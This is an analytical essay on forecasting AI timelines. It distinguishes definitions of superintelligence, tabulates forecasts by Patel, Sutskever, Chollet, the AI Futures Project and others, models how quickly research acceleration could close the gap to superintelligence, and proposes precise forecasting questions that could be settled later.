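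They also predict that uneven systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at nearly everything. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI works differently from the brain. But working differently doesn't by itself leave people an advantage. A pocket calculator works nothing like a person doing sums, yet it is better at all of them. Patel's data gap is a stronger reason to expect lasting weaknesses, because an inefficient learner will be worst at tasks that offer few examples to learn from. That reason wouldn't apply to a machine that learned as efficiently as people do. An AI may therefore get superhuman results in mathematics without human-level skill acquisition, but in practice it may need that ability to become a superintelligence without large gaps, unless someone can supply data for nearly everything people do.

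## What the answer changes in forecasts

A forecast for the first human-level learner gives too late a date for superintelligence if inefficient learners become superintelligent first, and too early a date if superintelligence requires a better kind of thinking. Forecasters can therefore expect all the same events and still disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive.

### One timeline, three dates

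Suppose everyone agreed on this invented timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2028 | AI matches the best human AI researchers but still needs far more examples than people do to learn other work |
| March 2029 | After companies have bought or generated data for nearly every occupation, AI far outperforms the best people in virtually all cognitive work, though it still learns inefficiently |
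| June 2030 | An AI with superhuman speed and memory learns new skills from as few examples as a capable adult |
| October 2034 | An AI solves problems that an ordinary mind could not solve at any speed, even with perfect notes |

The date of superintelligence then depends only on the definition:

| What the definition requires | Date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman results, however the system learned | March 2029 |
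| Human-level learning with superhuman speed and memory | June 2030 |
| A better kind of thinking | October 2034 |

The first and last dates are more than five years apart, although nobody disagrees about a single event.

If companies never found enough data for nursing, teaching and hundreds of other occupations, the March 2029 breakthrough wouldn't happen. People who judge by results would have to wait for the efficient learner and then give it time to train. Some of that training would have to happen in real time, so their date for superintelligence might be late 2031. If premise 3 is false, and speed and memory don't take such a learner far beyond the best people, the date could be as late as 2034.

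### What forecasters have predicted

Sutskever, Chollet and Patel have each forecast something close to the hypothetical system. In November 2025, Sutskever estimated that a machine that learns as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away. Chollet forecast AGI, which his foundation also defines by how well a system learns. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). In a Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay, Patel gave a date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

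Most of the forecasts from November 2026 are about results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give the AI Futures Project's dates for two milestones. The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. TED-AI is an AI that at least equals the top human experts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives his own odds for SAR. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now forecasts AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

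*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports the odds that Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, and AI researcher Ege Erdil give for AIs more competent than any human expert. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) covers recent revisions to forecasts, including one by the forecasting group Sentinel.

The milestone used by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

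| Forecaster | Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job as a person does | Even odds by 2032 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learns as well as a human | 2030 to 2045 |
| Chollet | March 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, since moved earlier |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
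| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Equals the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | More competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | More competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
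| Christiano | November 2026 | Able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |

Some of these dates have moved quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned an easier milestone than SAR, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By November, he and his colleagues expected SAR itself in 2027.

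Patel's change of mind is the most relevant to the hypothetical system. In June 2025 he thought AI was far from doing ordinary jobs because it couldn't learn from experience. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he still maintains that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, and he calls it totally wrong to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But he no longer expects AI to need those abilities before it can take over AI research. He thinks that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away, and that they will then produce AIs that equal the best experts in every field. On this view, AIs that learn inefficiently will come first and may invent AIs that learn efficiently.

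### Disagreements about words and about the world

A simple way to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart is to ask both forecasters for the odds of one precisely described event. If they give the same odds, they disagreed only about words.

Kokotajlo and Erdil really disagree by this test, because they give odds of over 50% and about 20% for the same milestone by the same date. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought either probability justified a serious plan. Erdil also expects substantial progress, including AI that in 2027 can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

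Forecast headlines also use "superintelligence" in different senses. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's forecast of TED-AI as a forecast of superintelligence. Patel likewise uses the word for AIs that are at least as good as the best experts. But in the AI Futures Project's own model, superintelligence has to go well beyond the best people. Mowshowitz describes even an SAR as a form of superintelligence. Someone who read only that a forecaster expected "superintelligence in 2027" could not tell which of these three quite different systems the forecaster meant.

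Christiano's milestone doesn't fit anywhere on that scale. An AI might be able to overthrow a government because it runs as millions of copies and is very good at breaking into computers, even if it is worse than people at many other kinds of work. A brilliant scientific mind with no access to the outside world might not be able to overthrow one.

Sutskever's range and the AI Futures Project's odds concern different milestones, so they need not conflict. An AI could equal the top experts in 2027 thanks to enormous amounts of training data, and the first human-level learner could follow in 2030. A gap of ten or fifteen years is harder to believe. Learning an unfamiliar job quickly is itself a cognitive task, so an AI that was very bad at it could hardly match people at virtually every cognitive task. An AI that was better than any human AI researcher could also work on making learning more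 efficient. Anyone who expects TED-AI in 2027 should therefore expect a human-level learner near the beginning of Sutskever's range, or before it.

### How long the gap might last

In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes a way to measure the gap between AGI and superintelligence. The gap ends when an AI with its own laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year. If such an AI began in 2030, the technology of 2031 would feel typical of 2130. This standard is much more demanding than matching experts, and it includes the time that experiments take.

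The main reason to expect a short gap is that AI can speed up AI research. The main reason to expect a long one is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A simple model combines them. Let s be how many times faster research becomes each time AI doubles in efficiency, and d be how many times more research the next doubling takes. Then:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × d ÷ s

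The table uses invented figures and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Research becomes faster by (s) | The next doubling is harder by (d) | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 20 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | 49 months | Nearly 17 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, and the model allows infinitely many doublings within 30 months, which is impossible. Something, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the process first. In the bottom row, AI still helps research, but progress slows down. Small differences in s and d therefore change the gap from a couple of years to decades, and nobody has measured either number well.

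Forecasters call the situation in the top row a software-only singularity if better software can cause it without more chips. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, that predicts superintelligence in around a year if such a singularity happens. Much of the disagreement is about whether it will happen.

#### How much AI already speeds up research

The recent forecasts rely heavily on a measurement by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues interpret this as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November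 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

They then forecast SAR in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in "research taste" (the ability to choose good experiments) in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028. Their full model, in which AI speeds up further AI progress, gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since most extend recent trends at the same few companies.

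Tadepalli thinks METR's figures could too easily be explained by another cause. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and that may account for some of the acceleration. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

He also doubts what researchers say about their own productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them as much as 12 times faster. Tadepalli's figures are consistent with research speed growing with the square root of the number of researchers. If so, even a sevenfold speed-up would be equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers, which strangely implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI.

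OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would have given up 40% of the staff to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that trade implies a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, overall progress is then only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, because research also needs computing power.

This is a useful correction to the polls, but the comparison isn't quite fair because GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant, and OpenAI's question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 had added. Multiplying Tadepalli's two effects, 1.24 and 1.12, makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, near the bottom of METR's range. His explanation is therefore possible but not the most likely reading of the measurement, and he accepts that the true effect of AI was probably larger than the survey implies.

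Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind caught up with OpenAI and Anthropic in public models during 2026, although its figures on automated research looked less impressive than Anthropic's. If automation already determined which lab was ahead, catching up should have been difficult.

#### From research to everything else

Even a perfect measurement of AI research wouldn't show how soon AI will master law or nursing. Tadepalli considers the step from SAR to TED-AI the most important disagreement, and points out that METR's report has no evidence about it. In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is another milestone on the same path. People who expect a longer gap think AI will first need data from other fields, which takes time to collect.

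The hypothetical system would largely avoid this delay because it needs few examples. Forethought estimates that data shortages would slow progress only modestly, but this estimate is more about AI research than the rest of the economy.

Patel's case for a short gap is that AI research resembles the mathematics AI already excels at. Companies want any recipe that makes training more efficient or models smarter, even without a new theory. A researcher who is very persistent and knows many neighbouring fields can find such recipes by combining existing ideas. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier than they did. If many such improvements remain to be found, d will be small for a while.

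In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips together. That will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think it will make the models dramatically different in nature. His argument is strongest if superintelligence requires an idea that faster experiments don't help to find. It is weaker if trial and error can lead to a better learning method, because easier experiments would then help researchers find it.

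Alexander suggests that progress might slow at the human level because people produced most of the training data, which makes it easier for a model to improve within the human range than beyond it. AI abilities are also uneven. The first AI to beat experts at some kind of work may do so by being far better at parts of it while still failing badly at others, whereas genius requires many skills working together.

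*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, expected AIs modestly better than people to be around for years, if not decades, before anything more extreme. It left open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. Three times would be realistic if progress consists of many small steps that each depend on an experiment, while a thousand times would require people to be missing breakthroughs that the existing data already support.

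Another estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's original scenario, "AI 2027", in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same transition would take about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July their preliminary figure was 75%, which would shorten the transition to 16 months. These calculations assume that the scenario had the right number of steps between the two milestones, which nobody can check yet.

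### From beginner to champion

Game-playing programs provide some evidence about how quickly machines pass through the human range. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, and that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range. She concluded that a general AI would probably also need some time to go from the level of a barely competent worker to that of an AI researcher, because combining many skills that each improve gradually wouldn't produce a sudden jump.

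She also considered why general AI might cross the human range faster. Each doubling of computing power added only 30 to 60 Elo points to chess programs. For comparison, she made a very rough estimate of the effect of doubling a person's brain size. Brain size varies by about 10% from person to person, so a brain twice the normal size would be about 7 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence, a person with that brain would be about 2 standard deviations more intelligent than average, which might be worth 300 Elo points. If general AI gained that much from each doubling of hardware, it would cross the human range much sooner. The estimate extends a weak correlation far beyond any real brain, and Grace called each part of it problematic.

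A reader commenting on her post raised a better objection for this question. The difference between a beginner and Kasparov is partly talent, but much of it is training, so people's ability to learn may vary much less than their skill at chess. The four decades measure how long programmers took to build better programs, whereas a human-level learner would improve by studying. If a person needs ten years to become a chess master, an equally efficient learner running a thousand times faster could do it in less than four days, provided its practice games were also a thousand times faster. It might then take much longer to surpass the best players.

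Recent systems have crossed parts of the human range in far less time than chess programs did. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in a little over five months, even with the standard harness. That is about a ninetieth of the time Grace found for chess, but the range was much narrower because the human baseline did not include world champions.

Mathematics is a fairer comparison. In Patel's account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any problems from a school competition in 2024. In 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. In about three years, they had improved from below an average pupil to beyond the best mathematicians, but only at solving well-defined problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds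 very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months generally happened in six to eighteen. This record is a good reason not to dismiss early dates because they sound extreme. It is weaker evidence about the gap between AGI and superintelligence, since none of the events in that period involved machines surpassing people at everything.

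### Questions that someone could settle

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. "Will superintelligence arrive by 2030?" doesn't meet this condition. A better question might be:

> Will one AI system beat each of ten leading professionals in at least 45 of 50 listed occupations before 1 January 2030? Judges must prefer its work in at least nine out of ten cases, after at most 30 days of preparation and at a cost of at most $1 million per occupation.

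The AI is compared with ten professionals, and an organisation would be harder to beat. The judges' preference only partly shows how much better the AI's work is, since they might prefer work that is just slightly better every time. For some occupations, it would be better to ask whether the AI can solve problems that none of the professionals could.

The limit on cost restricts how many copies the owner can run and for how long. The question should also specify which tools and harness the AI may use. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes how changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. A bet that an AI would pass 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September would have had no clear winner unless it specified the harness. A limit on cost wouldn't have settled the bet either, because ARC Prize spent more on the lower score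 (about $26,000) than on the higher one (about $18,800). ARC Prize also revised five of its figures after publishing them, so the question should specify which version counts.

Someone also has to judge whether a forecast has come true, and evaluators can disagree. GPT-6 Astra ranked first among 267 models in an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. Pixel Magazine reported that in an index by Artificial Analysis, the model only tied with its predecessor and ranked behind Claude Fable 5.1. Both organisations are independent of OpenAI, but they chose different tests.

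The 30 days of preparation matter most for the hypothetical system. With no preparation, it would fail because it lacked the skills. With 30 days at a hundred times human speed, it could fit in the equivalent of more than eight years of study, though it might still lose in occupations where practice has to happen in real time. With ten years, the question would mainly test premise 3. Forecasters who leave out the preparation period may give different odds for the same machine.

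The question should also specify whether unreleased models count, since companies use their best systems internally before they sell them. It should include a rule for resolving it if governments or companies stop development. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If a treaty halted the work in 2027, those forecasts would go untested, but an unconditional bet on 2027 would lose.
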